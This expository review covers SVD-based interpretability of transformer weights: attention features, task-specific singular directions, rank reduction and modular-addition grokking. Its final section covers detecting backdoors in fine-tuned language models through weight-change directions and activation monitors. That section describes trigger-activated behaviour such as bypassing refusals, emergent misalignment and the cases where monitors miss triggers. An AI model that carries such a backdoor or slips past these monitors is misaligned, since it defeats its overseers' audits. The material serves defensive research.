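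In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked why a singular vector should mean anything, and when the features that an attention head responds to match the singular vectors of its query–key product W_QᵀW_K. They treat a feature as a vector that consistently represents one thing and plays some role in the model.

They built a toy model in which both are visible. Each token is a sum of randomly chosen features with random strengths. The model has to recover the strengths from the token, which penalises overlap between features. It also has an attention head, which must give high scores to pairs of tokens that contain specified pairs of features. Training adjusts the feature vectors and the head together.

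Without an attention head, 20 features in ten dimensions settled into ten opposite pairs, spread evenly over the space. Franco and colleagues then added a head that had to respond to one feature in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and the corresponding left and right singular vectors matched the two features. Those two features had also become perpendicular to all the others.

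Three of their theorems explain the match for one pair of features, x in the query and y in the key, while all features stay fixed. Let Σ_X be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all the query features, and Σ_Y the same sum for the key features. The target attention scores come from the matrix

α(Σ_X⁻¹x)(Σ_Y⁻¹y)ᵀ,

where α is a positive number. The theorems show that this rank-one matrix is the only one that minimises the expected loss. If the features are spread evenly, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors are exactly x and y.

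When the features are spread unevenly across directions, the head learns a detector for the feature instead of the feature's own direction. For example, suppose the total squared length of the features is four times larger along one axis of a plane than along the other. A feature halfway between the axes then has a cosine of 0.86 with its singular vector. The third theorem guarantees a cosine of at least 0.96 if the eigenvalues of Σ_X and Σ_Y are within 5 percent of their average. At 10 percent the guaranteed cosine drops to 0.62, and beyond about 11 percent the theorem gives no guarantee.

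These theorems assume that the target is a rank-one rule, so they don't explain why a real head would learn one. They show that if a head must implement such a rule, only one set of directions works.

Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so several features can match them only if the features are nearly perpendicular too. The fourth theorem therefore holds the head fixed and lets the features change. It assumes that one pair of features already matches the head's top singular vectors, that the loss penalises overlap between features, and that some perpendicular arrangement fits the attention targets equally well. Under these assumptions, another pair's key feature must become perpendicular to the aligned key feature.

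A larger run tested the combined effect, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 attended pairs. The target scores fell in equal steps from 26 for the most important pair to 7 for the least. All 40 attended features matched singular vectors, and the singular values had the same order as the target scores. The attended features also became perpendicular to the rest. If the attended features were also exactly perpendicular to one another, the 60 ignored features would have to fit in the remaining ten dimensions.

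In a smaller run with four pairs, the features aligned one at a time, starting with the most important. Deep linear networks learn their modes in a similar order. The singular vectors tended to move first, and the features then rotated toward them.

In this model, the match can fail when feature pairs are rare or outnumber the head's dimensions. Franco and colleagues varied the probability p that a token contains a given feature. All four pairs still matched their expected singular vectors at p = 0.074, but only two did at p = 0.038 and one at p = 0.02. They attribute this to some pairs occurring too rarely for the model to learn. At p = 0.038, both members of a pair are present in only about 0.14 percent of token pairs. When the head had more pairs to learn than dimensions, the least important pairs shared its weakest singular vector. In both cases, looking for one direction per feature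 would miss the rare or minor features.

### Sparse attention in GPT-2 and Pythia

Real models have no list of true features to compare with, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the match. The score between a query token r and a key token s is a sum over singular directions:

rᵀW_QᵀW_Ks = Σ σₖ(r·uₖ)(vₖ·s).

If an attention head responds to a few features and each matches a singular direction, only a few terms should be large. A head distributes its attention by comparing tokens, so the researchers first subtracted the average score of the other tokens.

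They ran Pythia-160M on a single prompt from a standard test called indirect object identification, in which the model must complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. They examined 12 heads that earlier work had identified as important for this task. The terms were spread out at the start of training, but by the end they were concentrated in a few directions, usually one to four. Most of the heads examined in GPT-2 also needed few directions.

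As a control, Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values. The concentration disappeared, so it doesn't follow merely from a head having low rank or a few large singular values. This is good evidence that the singular vectors are a special basis for these heads. But the researchers note that some singular vectors may match directions that many features share, so the result is weaker evidence about what the vectors mean.

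The count of directions can also be too low, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. If the terms are 10 and −9, the total is 1, so the first term reaches it alone and the count is one, even though both terms matter. Several of the Pythia heads had large positive and negative terms. The measure that Franco and colleagues tracked through training uses absolute values, so it avoids this problem.

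In Pythia, the largest terms often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. Keeping only the directions with the largest singular values would have removed these terms.

### Finding the directions that a task needs

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used training to select singular directions. They decomposed the MLP matrices and every attention head's query–key and value–output products in GPT-2 Small, and gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to keep as few directions as possible while reproducing the model's predictions on one task. In the value–output and MLP matrices, they replaced activations along masked-out directions with those from an altered prompt, rather than with zero, to keep the activations within their usual range.

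| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Completing a later year | 95.2% | – | – | 0.33 |

The pronoun result is the most convincing. The low exact match on the year task shows that removing 95 percent of directions can change many answers. The remaining sets are also large, since the decomposed matrices have about 37,000 singular directions in total and 9 percent of that is more than 3,000.

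The masks reproduced the model's predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping random directions. This agrees with the Pythia result that the size of a direction's singular value is a poor guide to how much the model uses that direction.

Ahmad and colleagues also examined head 9.6, which earlier work had identified as copying names. Its top query–key direction responded mostly to the first token of any text. The seventh separated names (average score 3.5) from action words (−4.4), and the 28th responded to names. An auditor who inspected only the top direction would have learned nothing specific to the task.

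In the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of gender-related directions with the average values for the opposite gender, and amplified the singular values by up to 20 times. Almost all the model's predictions then changed to the other pronoun. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but such strong amplification doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on them. They say that the causal role of individual directions remains unsettled.

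Xue and Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies a similar idea to the MLP layers of GPT-2 models. It treats each singular piece as a detector, which responds to a pattern in the input, joined to an effector, which changes the output. A contribution score estimates how much each piece directly affects a prediction. The method finds the dominant pieces orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model, such as a sparse autoencoder. Together the pieces reproduce the weights exactly, as they do in any complete SVD, so this is not evidence that the pieces have a clear meaning.

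### Whole matrices or tiles

An SVD of a whole weight matrix can miss structure that involves only some of a layer's inputs. Manvi and Tajreen therefore split each matrix into tiles, which are blocks of columns usually 512 wide, and took the top two singular directions of each tile. They scored each output direction by its share of the squared length of the layer's real outputs, minus the share for a random direction. In the MLP output matrix of layer 12, directions from the tiles scored 0.122 on average, compared with 0.015 for directions from an SVD of the whole matrix and 0.018 for the columns with the largest norms.

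This comparison favours tiles because directions from different tiles can overlap, while the output directions of a whole-matrix SVD are perpendicular. The shares of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. With the default settings, the 9,216 columns form 18 tiles and give 36 directions, and 36 directions from a whole-matrix SVD can't average more than 0.028. The tiles' score of 0.122 is possible only if their directions overlap. In the attention output matrices, eight directions from a whole-matrix SVD can average at most 0.125. They scored 0.102 in layer 18, close to that maximum, while the tiles scored 0.383. The scores therefore show that tiles give strong output directions, but not that they give more of them.

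Manvi and Tajreen report that all 182 matrices passed their tests, but the criteria were lenient. For example, a rank correlation of 0.05 between a direction's predicted and actual effects on token scores was enough to pass, as was an overlap of two tokens between their top 20s. The procedure also tried several settings and kept the best one that passed. The measurements by layer are more informative than the pass rate.

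### Editing an image model

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) compared meaningful edits with random ones in a version of CLIP. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so a direction in the image network can be described with ordinary phrases instead of single tokens. They decomposed the value–output product of each attention head in the last four layers and expressed each output direction as a sum of a few related phrases. One direction combined phrases such as "pink red" and "scarlet reds", and another described winter scenes.

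The researchers tested these descriptions on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which some birds appear against an unusual background. A language model chose the directions whose descriptions were about backgrounds, and the researchers set the singular values of those directions to zero. In three other tasks, they strengthened directions related to the class names and weakened the rest.

| Task | Original accuracy | Random edit | Chosen edit |
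|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all images | 73.5% | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9% | 45.1% | 70.6% |
| Flowers | 76.5% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Aircraft | 36.6% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Textures | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.9% |

The Waterbirds result is the best evidence among these studies that a description of a singular direction can be correct and useful. The descriptions came from the weights alone, yet they predicted which removals would help. The random edits removed the same number of singular values, but not values of matching strength. This matters less than usual here because the chosen edits improved accuracy, which stronger random damage probably wouldn't do.

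The edits had much less effect in another test, which aimed to make the model retrieve safe content even for unsafe queries. Success rose only from 29.3 to 29.5 percent for text queries and from 38.9 to 40.4 percent for images. A model trained for this purpose reached 46.3 and 62.3 percent. Gentile and colleagues also applied their method to weight changes from fine-tuning and found that most of the leading directions related to the new task.

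### When small singular values matter

Removing weak directions sometimes improves a model's answers. *The Truth Is in There*, by Sharma, Ash and Misra, describes LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which keeps only the strongest few directions of a chosen matrix and involves no further training. On CounterFact, a test of factual knowledge, the best change to a single matrix raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 13.1 to 24.0 percent. Changing several layers raised it to 29.2 percent.

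Removing the weak pieces helped most on questions about facts that were rare in the training data. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak pieces, the model often gave a wrong answer of the right type, or a common word such as "the". They suggest that the strong and weak pieces favour different answers, and that the model outputs a common word when the two are combined. For instance, the strong pieces might give the correct answer a score of 2 and "the" a score of 1.5. If the weak pieces raise the score of "the" to 2.5, the model outputs "the", and removing them restores the correct answer.

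Other evidence suggests the opposite. As described earlier, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on knowledge questions fell to about chance when Dewage and colleagues removed directions within the noise range from its value matrices.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Sharma and colleagues found large gains mainly in late MLP layers, and the same treatment was harmful in early ones. Dewage and colleagues changed attention matrices throughout the model. LASER also searches for the matrix and amount of reduction that work best on each task's validation set, so its results show that some removals help, but not that a typical one does. Even with the best setting, GPT-J's accuracy on HotPotQA, a harder question-answering test, fell from 19.6 to 19.5 percent.

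The effect of removing weak directions also depends on what is measured. The MLP reductions that improved GPT-J's factual answers slightly worsened its predictions of ordinary text, raising perplexity from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. Weak directions can therefore interfere with one task and help with another. Two measures can also disagree on the same task. When the model identified gender from biographies, accuracy rose from 70.9 to 97.5 percent, but the loss also increased, from 3.86 to 4.20.

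Singular values alone don't show which directions are safe to ignore. Before discarding any, an auditor should rank them by the size of σ(v·x) on real inputs, checking each direction's largest value as well as its average to catch directions that are used only rarely.

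## A full run where the answer is known: modular addition

Researchers have worked out the algorithm that many small networks learn when trained on modular addition, so we can predict what an SVD of their weights should show and compare the prediction with measurements. We can't check a language model's singular directions this way, because nobody has a complete account of what the model computes.

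### The task and the algorithm

The input is a pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, and the correct answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. In what is now a standard example of grokking, the transformer quickly fitted all its training examples but did poorly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 epochs, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

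The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The computation then has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

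The score is highest when c is the correct answer. Adding 113 to c changes the angle by a whole number of full turns, so the model needs no separate step to take the remainder. With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one (0.998 against 1). The wrong answers that score this high differ between frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the others. Nanda and colleagues' main model used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

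An auditor couldn't have known these numbers in advance. According to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier account of the same project, a separate solution exists for each of the 56 possible frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) attributes the choice among them to the random starting weights and to competition between frequencies, with weight decay setting a threshold that a frequency must reach to survive.

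### What an SVD should find

The best matrix to decompose is the one that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 scores. It is the product of the MLP output matrix and the unembedding matrix. No activation function separates the two, and removing the skip connection around the MLP left the model's accuracy unchanged.

According to the algorithm, each frequency gives this product two output directions. One lists cos(wc) for every answer c, and the other lists sin(wc). The two lists are perpendicular and equally long, and lists for different frequencies are perpendicular too. The algorithm also needs the cosine and the sine in equal amounts. If their strengths are α and β, the score becomes

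α cos(ws)cos(wc) + β sin(ws)sin(wc) = ½(α + β) cos(w(s − c)) + ½(α − β) cos(w(s + c)),

where s = a + b. The last term favours the wrong answer c = −s, and it disappears only if α = β. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the two strengths differed by at most 2.4 percent for any frequency.

If the neurons also carry the two waves equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, the singular values should come in nearly equal pairs, and the rank should be twice the number of frequencies. The stable rank would be 10 for five equally strong frequencies and would approach 2 if one dominated. It would not fall to 1, so an auditor looking only for rank-one matrices would miss this solution.

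The measurements support the prediction for the output weights. Nanda and colleagues approximated the neuron-to-score matrix with ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with an error under 0.55 percent of the matrix's norm. Keeping only the part of the neurons' activity along these directions halved the loss. Removing that part raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from giving every answer the same probability.

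In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) decomposed the final weights of a recurrent network trained on the same task. The network used six frequencies, and the 12 significant singular vectors of its unembedding matrix formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. The table shows how many directions each matrix needed to keep accuracy at 100 percent.

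| Matrix | Directions available | Directions needed | Twice the number of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 113 | 12 | 12 |
| Input to hidden state | 256 | 12 | 12 |
| Hidden state to hidden state | 256 | 32 | 12 |
| Unembedding | 113 | 12 | 12 |

The hidden-to-hidden matrix is an exception to the rule of two directions per frequency. In other training runs, the number of frequencies varied between six and eight, and the rank of the other three matrices was always twice that number.

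Accuracy stayed at 99.4 percent or higher when Rangamani removed any single frequency, because the others were enough to determine the answer. It fell to 87.3 percent with three removed, 28.3 percent with four, and chance with all six. An auditor who tested each pair separately might therefore have concluded that none of them mattered.

A network can also use a Fourier algorithm without having low-rank weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. With 113 numbers, such an MLP would use all 56 frequencies. If each contributes a cosine and a sine, the output matrix has rank 112 out of a possible 113. Its singular values would then give little sign that the network had found a simple rule.

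### Rank and the moment of grokking

Yunis and colleagues tracked the singular values of a one-layer transformer as it trained on modular addition. They compared four combinations of training data and weight decay, measuring effective rank by entropy.

| Share of pairs in training | Weight decay | Performance on unseen pairs | Rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | Stayed poor | Stayed high |
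| 30% | 1.0 | Improved suddenly, long after memorisation | Fell at the same time |
| 70% | None | Improved gradually | Fell |
| 90% | None | Improved | Fell from the beginning of training |

Low rank therefore accompanied generalisation with and without weight decay. The total size of the weights was less closely related to generalisation. Both networks generalised, but the one trained on 90 percent of the pairs had many singular values above 1, while the grokked network had mostly singular values close to zero. Yunis and colleagues caution that high-rank solutions might also generalise, which is consistent with the MLPs that use every frequency.

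The drop in rank was a late sign of the new algorithm. Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network memorised its examples until epoch 1,400, built the Fourier algorithm from then until epoch 9,400, and removed the memorised solution between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. During the second phase, performance on unseen pairs hardly changed, but removing the five key frequencies from the scores increasingly hurt performance on the training examples. So the network was already relying on the algorithm before it could generalise. The weights became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly in the third phase, when test loss also fell suddenly.

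In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), weight decay likewise removes unneeded frequencies from an existing Fourier solution. Rank can therefore fall either because an old solution is being removed or because a new one is forming.

Yunis and colleagues found that the final low-rank solution emerged gradually from the middle of the singular value spectrum. They also found that alignment between the embedding and the first attention matrix began early in training, among directions of middling strength, and moved towards the strongest ones. An auditor who inspected only the top few directions of an early checkpoint, before grokking, could have missed the part of the network that would later generalise.

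### Which layers line up

Lee repeated the task on a much larger scale, training 512 five-layer ReLU networks with AdamW and another 512 with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every gradient step. The starting matrices were orthogonal and of ordinary size, so small initialisation can't explain the results.

Orthogonal matrices have the highest possible stable rank, so layers two to four started at 256 and the last layer at 113. Under AdamW, the mean stable rank of these layers fell to about 6 or 7 by step 4,000 and stayed in that range. Some of this fall comes from the loss of the starting weights, which weight decay had shrunk to about 2 percent of their original size by step 4,000.

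These layers became low rank first and aligned later, whereas in the linear theory they align as they grow. The cosine between neighbouring layers' leading directions was about 0.4 at step 10,000, between 0.81 and 0.97 at step 30,000, and close to 1 from step 50,000. Unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.05.

Late in training, the largest singular value in each of these layers was only 3 to 4 percent above the second (11 percent in the last layer under SGLD). A cosine and a sine of the same frequency would produce nearly equal values like these, but near-equality alone doesn't show that the two directions are waves. Directions this close in strength are best compared as a group, so Lee also measured the overlap between neighbouring layers' five strongest directions. Under AdamW, it was at least 0.98 for every pair, so the alignment didn't depend on the order of the singular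 values.

In the SGLD networks, alignment failed between layers two and three. Their average cosine stayed at 0.04, no better than chance, and the overlap of their top five directions was also at chance level. Late in training, the average cosine was 0.40 between layers three and four and 0.28 between layers four and five.

Lee traced this failure to neurons that ReLU switches off. Before ReLU acts, a layer's leading output direction can include negative values, which never reach the next layer. Lee measured how much of the squared signal along that direction came from switched-off neurons. The ratio was 0.57 for layer two, so layer three mostly didn't receive the pattern it needed to match. The ratio was only 0.05 for layer three and 0.18 for layer four. In the AdamW networks, the corresponding ratio for the top five directions averaged below 0.005, and all the neighbouring layers lined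 up.

Noise also hid some of the alignment. With Lee's settings, the noise SGLD adds to the weights is enough on its own to produce singular values of up to about 5.5 in a 256-by-256 layer. At step 20,000, only 0.2 percent of the networks had a singular value above the noise in every layer from two to five, but by step 40,000, 92 percent did. Over the same period, the cosine rose from 0.06 to 0.35 for layers three and four, and from 0.08 to 0.54 for layers four and five. Layers two and three still didn't line up, although their learned directions were also above the noise.

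Fourteen of the AdamW networks fitted every training example but never got more than 3 percent of the unseen pairs right. Their neighbouring layers were just as well aligned as those of the other 498, with a mean cosine of 0.98 compared with 0.96. Strong alignment is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the general rule.

### A contrary result and a subtraction error

In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about rank. Xu trained transformers on three tasks at once: addition, multiplication and x² + y², all modulo 97. The networks grokked in all 15 combinations of three model sizes and five weight decay strengths. For each weight matrix, Xu subtracted the initial weights from the final ones and computed the singular values of the difference. These were spread so widely that Xu called the matrices "effectively full-rank".

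Xu also tried to rebuild the networks by keeping only some directions of each matrix's weight change and adding the result to the initial weights. With 64 directions per matrix in the shared part of the transformer, accuracy ranged from 3 to 87 percent, depending on the model and the weight decay. When Xu instead treated all the weights as one long list of numbers and found the main directions in which they moved during training, five directions were enough to recover 93 to 99 percent accuracy. Xu concluded that training follows a simple path but the solution is spread across full-rank matrices.

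A comparison with random matrices casts doubt on this conclusion. The calculations below are not in Xu's paper. The table shows the share of a matrix's directions needed to hold 90 and 99 percent of its squared norm. Each layer of Xu's transformers appears to have four square attention matrices and two MLP matrices that are twice as long as they are wide, so the third row averages over that mix.

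| Matrix | Share needed for 90% | Share needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Random, square | 51% | 77% |
| Random, twice as long as wide | 66% | 93% |
| Random, average for one layer | 56% | 82% |
| Xu's weight changes, two smaller models | 50–52% | about 80% |
| Xu's weight changes, largest model | 44–50% | 77–80% |

Xu's weight changes are only slightly more concentrated than pure noise, and the initial weights are a likely source of that noise. As described earlier, if decay has already erased the initial weights, subtracting them puts them into the weight change with their sign reversed. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1.0, only a fraction e⁻²⁵ (about one part in 70 billion) of the initial weights remains after 25,000 steps, so the weight change contains nearly all of them.

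This error could produce all of Xu's main findings. If a network learned nothing and its weights only decayed to zero, its weight change would be the negative of its random start, so every matrix's change would look full rank. But all the weights together, treated as a single vector, would move in a straight line towards zero, so one direction would describe the whole path. Xu also tried a joint decomposition, which treated each matrix's change as a vector and looked for patterns shared between matrices. It failed unless Xu kept every component. The same would happen with independent random matrices, because their vectors are almost perpendicular.

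The error would also make it harmful to drop singular directions from the weight change. Those directions are needed to cancel the initial weights, so dropping them puts part of the random initial weights back into the network. If the weight change were mostly noise, keeping 64 of 128 directions would restore about 11 percent of a square matrix's initial squared norm, and about 21 percent for the longer MLP matrices. The network could then fail even if the trained weights were low rank.

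Stronger weight decay made Xu's reconstructions much worse. The training times show that this did not happen because stronger decay erased more of the initial weights.

| Model | Weight decay | Approximate steps until grokking | Fraction of initial weights left | Accuracy with 64 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.1 | 157,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 67% |
| Smallest | 1.0 | 25,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5% |
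| Largest | 1.0 | 6,400 | 0.002 | 8.2% |

Even the weakest decay had erased almost everything in the smallest model. More plausibly, stronger decay leaves smaller learned weights, so the same amount of restored noise does more damage. This would fit Xu's observation that decay hardly changed the overall shape of the spectrum, since the same kind of random matrix would dominate every weight change. In the largest model, the share of directions needed for 90 percent of the squared norm rose from 44 to 50 percent as decay increased, which a shrinking learned part would cause. The two smaller models showed no clear trend.

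Some of Xu's results are harder to explain this way. The output layers for the three tasks kept more than 99 percent accuracy with 64 directions, although Xu subtracted their initial weights too. These layers had only 97 directions in total, so the cut would restore only about 6 percent of their initial squared norm, and no later layer could amplify the error. In the largest model, 64 directions are only a quarter of the total, so the cut should restore more noise than in the smallest model. Yet the largest model's accuracy at the weakest decay was slightly higher, at 74 percent compared with 67. Its learned weights may have been larger relative to its initial weights, or a wider network may tolerate more noise.

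The final weights might also really be high rank, since three tasks need more directions than one task does. If each task used five frequencies and shared none of its directions with the others, the network would need about 30 of its 128 directions. In a companion paper, *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), Xu reports that scaling the weights up or down by 5 percent destroyed performance. Networks that fragile might fail after any change that shrinks their weights. But the same paper decomposes the attention weights themselves and reports that one direction came to dominate the query and key matrices when the networks grokked. That is hard to reconcile with a completely flat spectrum, although one dominant direction can coexist with many weaker ones that matter.

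Decomposing the final weights directly would settle the question. If a few dozen directions accounted for nearly all the squared norm and were enough to preserve accuracy, the apparent full rank would have come from the subtraction. If half the directions were still necessary, Xu's conclusion would hold. The test requires only the final checkpoints and the same code without the subtraction.

### What the singular vectors leave out

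An SVD of the output weights in Nanda and colleagues' network would have shown that about ten directions mattered and that they came in pairs. Finding out what those directions represented would have taken more work.

Within each nearly equal pair, the SVD's choice of directions is arbitrary, and rotating a cosine and a sine into each other only shifts the waves along the number line. Reading one direction through the vocabulary, as in the previous section, would therefore be confusing. For frequency 42, the highest-scoring numbers for a wave that peaks at 0 are 0, 35, 78, 43 and 70. An equally valid decomposition could return a wave that peaks at 1, whose highest-scoring numbers are 1, 36, 79, 44 and 71. It is hard to see a wave in either list, and they share no numbers.

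Plotting both directions of a pair together works better. If we use each number's entries in the two singular vectors as its coordinates, the numbers lie on a circle, and rotating the basis only turns the circle. For frequency 42, each number is 42/113 of a full turn from the previous one, so we can read the frequency from the plot. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* mentions such a circle in the first two principal components of the trained embedding.

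This approach fails when two frequencies have similar strengths, because the SVD can then mix their planes. Rangamani found clean pairs in the unembedding matrix, but the leading piece of another matrix combined frequencies 47 and 29. A Fourier transform separates them because it uses a fixed set of waves that doesn't depend on the frequencies' strengths. But someone has to think of trying it, and Nanda and colleagues had a reason to because they had noticed that attention patterns and neuron activity repeated at regular intervals as the inputs changed.

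Six frequencies had a sizeable norm in the embedding, but only five played a significant part in later layers. An SVD of the embedding alone could not have shown which frequency the network hardly used.

The SVD of these matrices also can't reveal the trigonometric identity, because the network multiplies the waves through nonlinear operations in its attention and MLP layers. To confirm that the identity was being used, Nanda and colleagues ran the network on its inputs and projected the neurons' activity onto the ten directions. A single wave in a + b explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance along each direction. They also found that products and sums of waves at one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance in 433 of the 512 individual neurons. In this network, many individual neurons were easier to interpret than the singular vectors, which combine the activity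 of many neurons and can mix different frequencies.

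## Looking for hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may run the model on many ordinary inputs and never see the behaviour. If a piece σuvᵀ of some weight matrix produces the behaviour, v·x may stay close to zero on all those inputs, so the recorded activations show almost nothing of the piece. The weights contain the piece either way, so SVD should have its clearest advantage over activation-based methods in finding backdoors.

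*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) illustrates how hard hidden behaviour can be to find. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. Principal component analysis of the model's activations separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained ten.

### What fine-tuning adds

Many shared models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. An auditor can subtract the base weights and decompose only the change, ΔW. This removes what is left of the random initial weights and everything the model learned in its original training, both of which could otherwise obscure the effects of fine-tuning.

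Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple argument for why ΔW might have a few strong directions. Suppose training repeatedly adjusts a matrix to change its output for a single input v. Each step of gradient descent adds −ηgvᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient with respect to the output. Since v is the same at every step, the total change has rank one even though g varies. A trigger that occurs in many training examples gives a layer similar inputs each time, so the change it causes should also be roughly rank one. Unlike the theory of deep linear networks, this argument doesn't assume small starting weights or imply that neighbouring layers will align.

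As with initial weights, the auditor should subtract only the fraction of the base weights that remains after weight decay. Even a tiny shrinkage matters, because fine-tuning itself may change the weights by less. For example, 1,500 steps with an average learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1 shrink the base weights by 0.15 percent. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which used no decay, reports changes of only 0.06 to 0.11 percent of the base weights' norm. Without the correction, the strongest directions in ΔW could be those of the base model.

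### Monitoring the new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan decompose ΔW for each layer's attention output matrix and second MLP matrix, which write to the model's residual stream. They keep the 20 strongest output directions of each ΔW. While the model handles ordinary conversations, a monitor records the highest and lowest cosine between the activations and each direction. It flags any later input that produces a cosine outside a direction's range, then widens that range to include it.

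A counting argument gives an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. Among n similar inputs, the newest has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value along any one direction and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. The method skips the last three layers, so it monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. After 45,000 ordinary conversations, the limit is about 5 percent. The measured rates were below 1 percent, probably because many directions give false alarms on the same inputs and the monitor allows a small tolerance.

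| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered prompts flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, two kinds of trigger | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
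| Poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93 to 100 percent detection, which leaves out the second row. They attribute that failure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor learned to treat them as normal. Retraining the model with rarer trigger words raised detection before the reply to 53 percent, but detection by the end of the reply was still only 70 percent. Common trigger words therefore probably don't fully explain the failure.

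The five models trained on poisoned human feedback show why directions are more useful than the overall size of a change. A method that flagged the inputs where the fine-tuned and base models' activations differed most caught 12 to 97 percent of triggered prompts, depending on the model. Safety training had also changed the activations, sometimes by more than the backdoor had. The monitor could separate the two changes, so it caught at least 98.7 percent in every model.

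Results from the same five models also show how much the subtraction matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without it, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt for two models but only 41, 7 and 6 percent for the other three. Detection was this low even though they used narrower normal ranges, which raised false alarms to about 10 percent. For the last two models, detection before the reply was therefore no better than chance. The researchers suspect that noise from the initial weights was the cause.

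Even after subtraction, the useful direction may not be the strongest. In one model, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from other prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

An auditor with no specific suspicion can also use the directions to explore a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had a language model summarise the most extreme conversations for each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, but for only one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its replies, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama. But this search can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

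### Low rank is a poor warning sign

A LoRA adapter of rank 8 gives ΔW at most eight nonzero singular values, whatever the training data. This low rank comes from the fine-tuning method, so it can't be used to distinguish a backdoor from a harmless new skill.

An extreme example comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust the effect is, credits 2025 work with producing it through a single rank-one adapter. The paper uses the same setup to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on examples of risky financial advice.

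The adapter adds 256(a·x)b to a layer's output, where a and b are vectors learned in training. SVD adds no information here, because a and b, scaled to length one, are already the singular vectors. Interpreting them would still require the tests described earlier, such as comparing a·x on financial questions and on unrelated ones. The rank doesn't reveal hidden behaviour, because an adapter trained on sound financial advice would also have rank one.

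Poisoned adapters can still differ from clean ones in other ways. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computed five statistics from the singular values of each of four attention matrices. A simple classifier trained on these 20 numbers labelled every test adapter correctly for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the size of each adapter's change to the weights was enough to separate all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones in the study's own collection.

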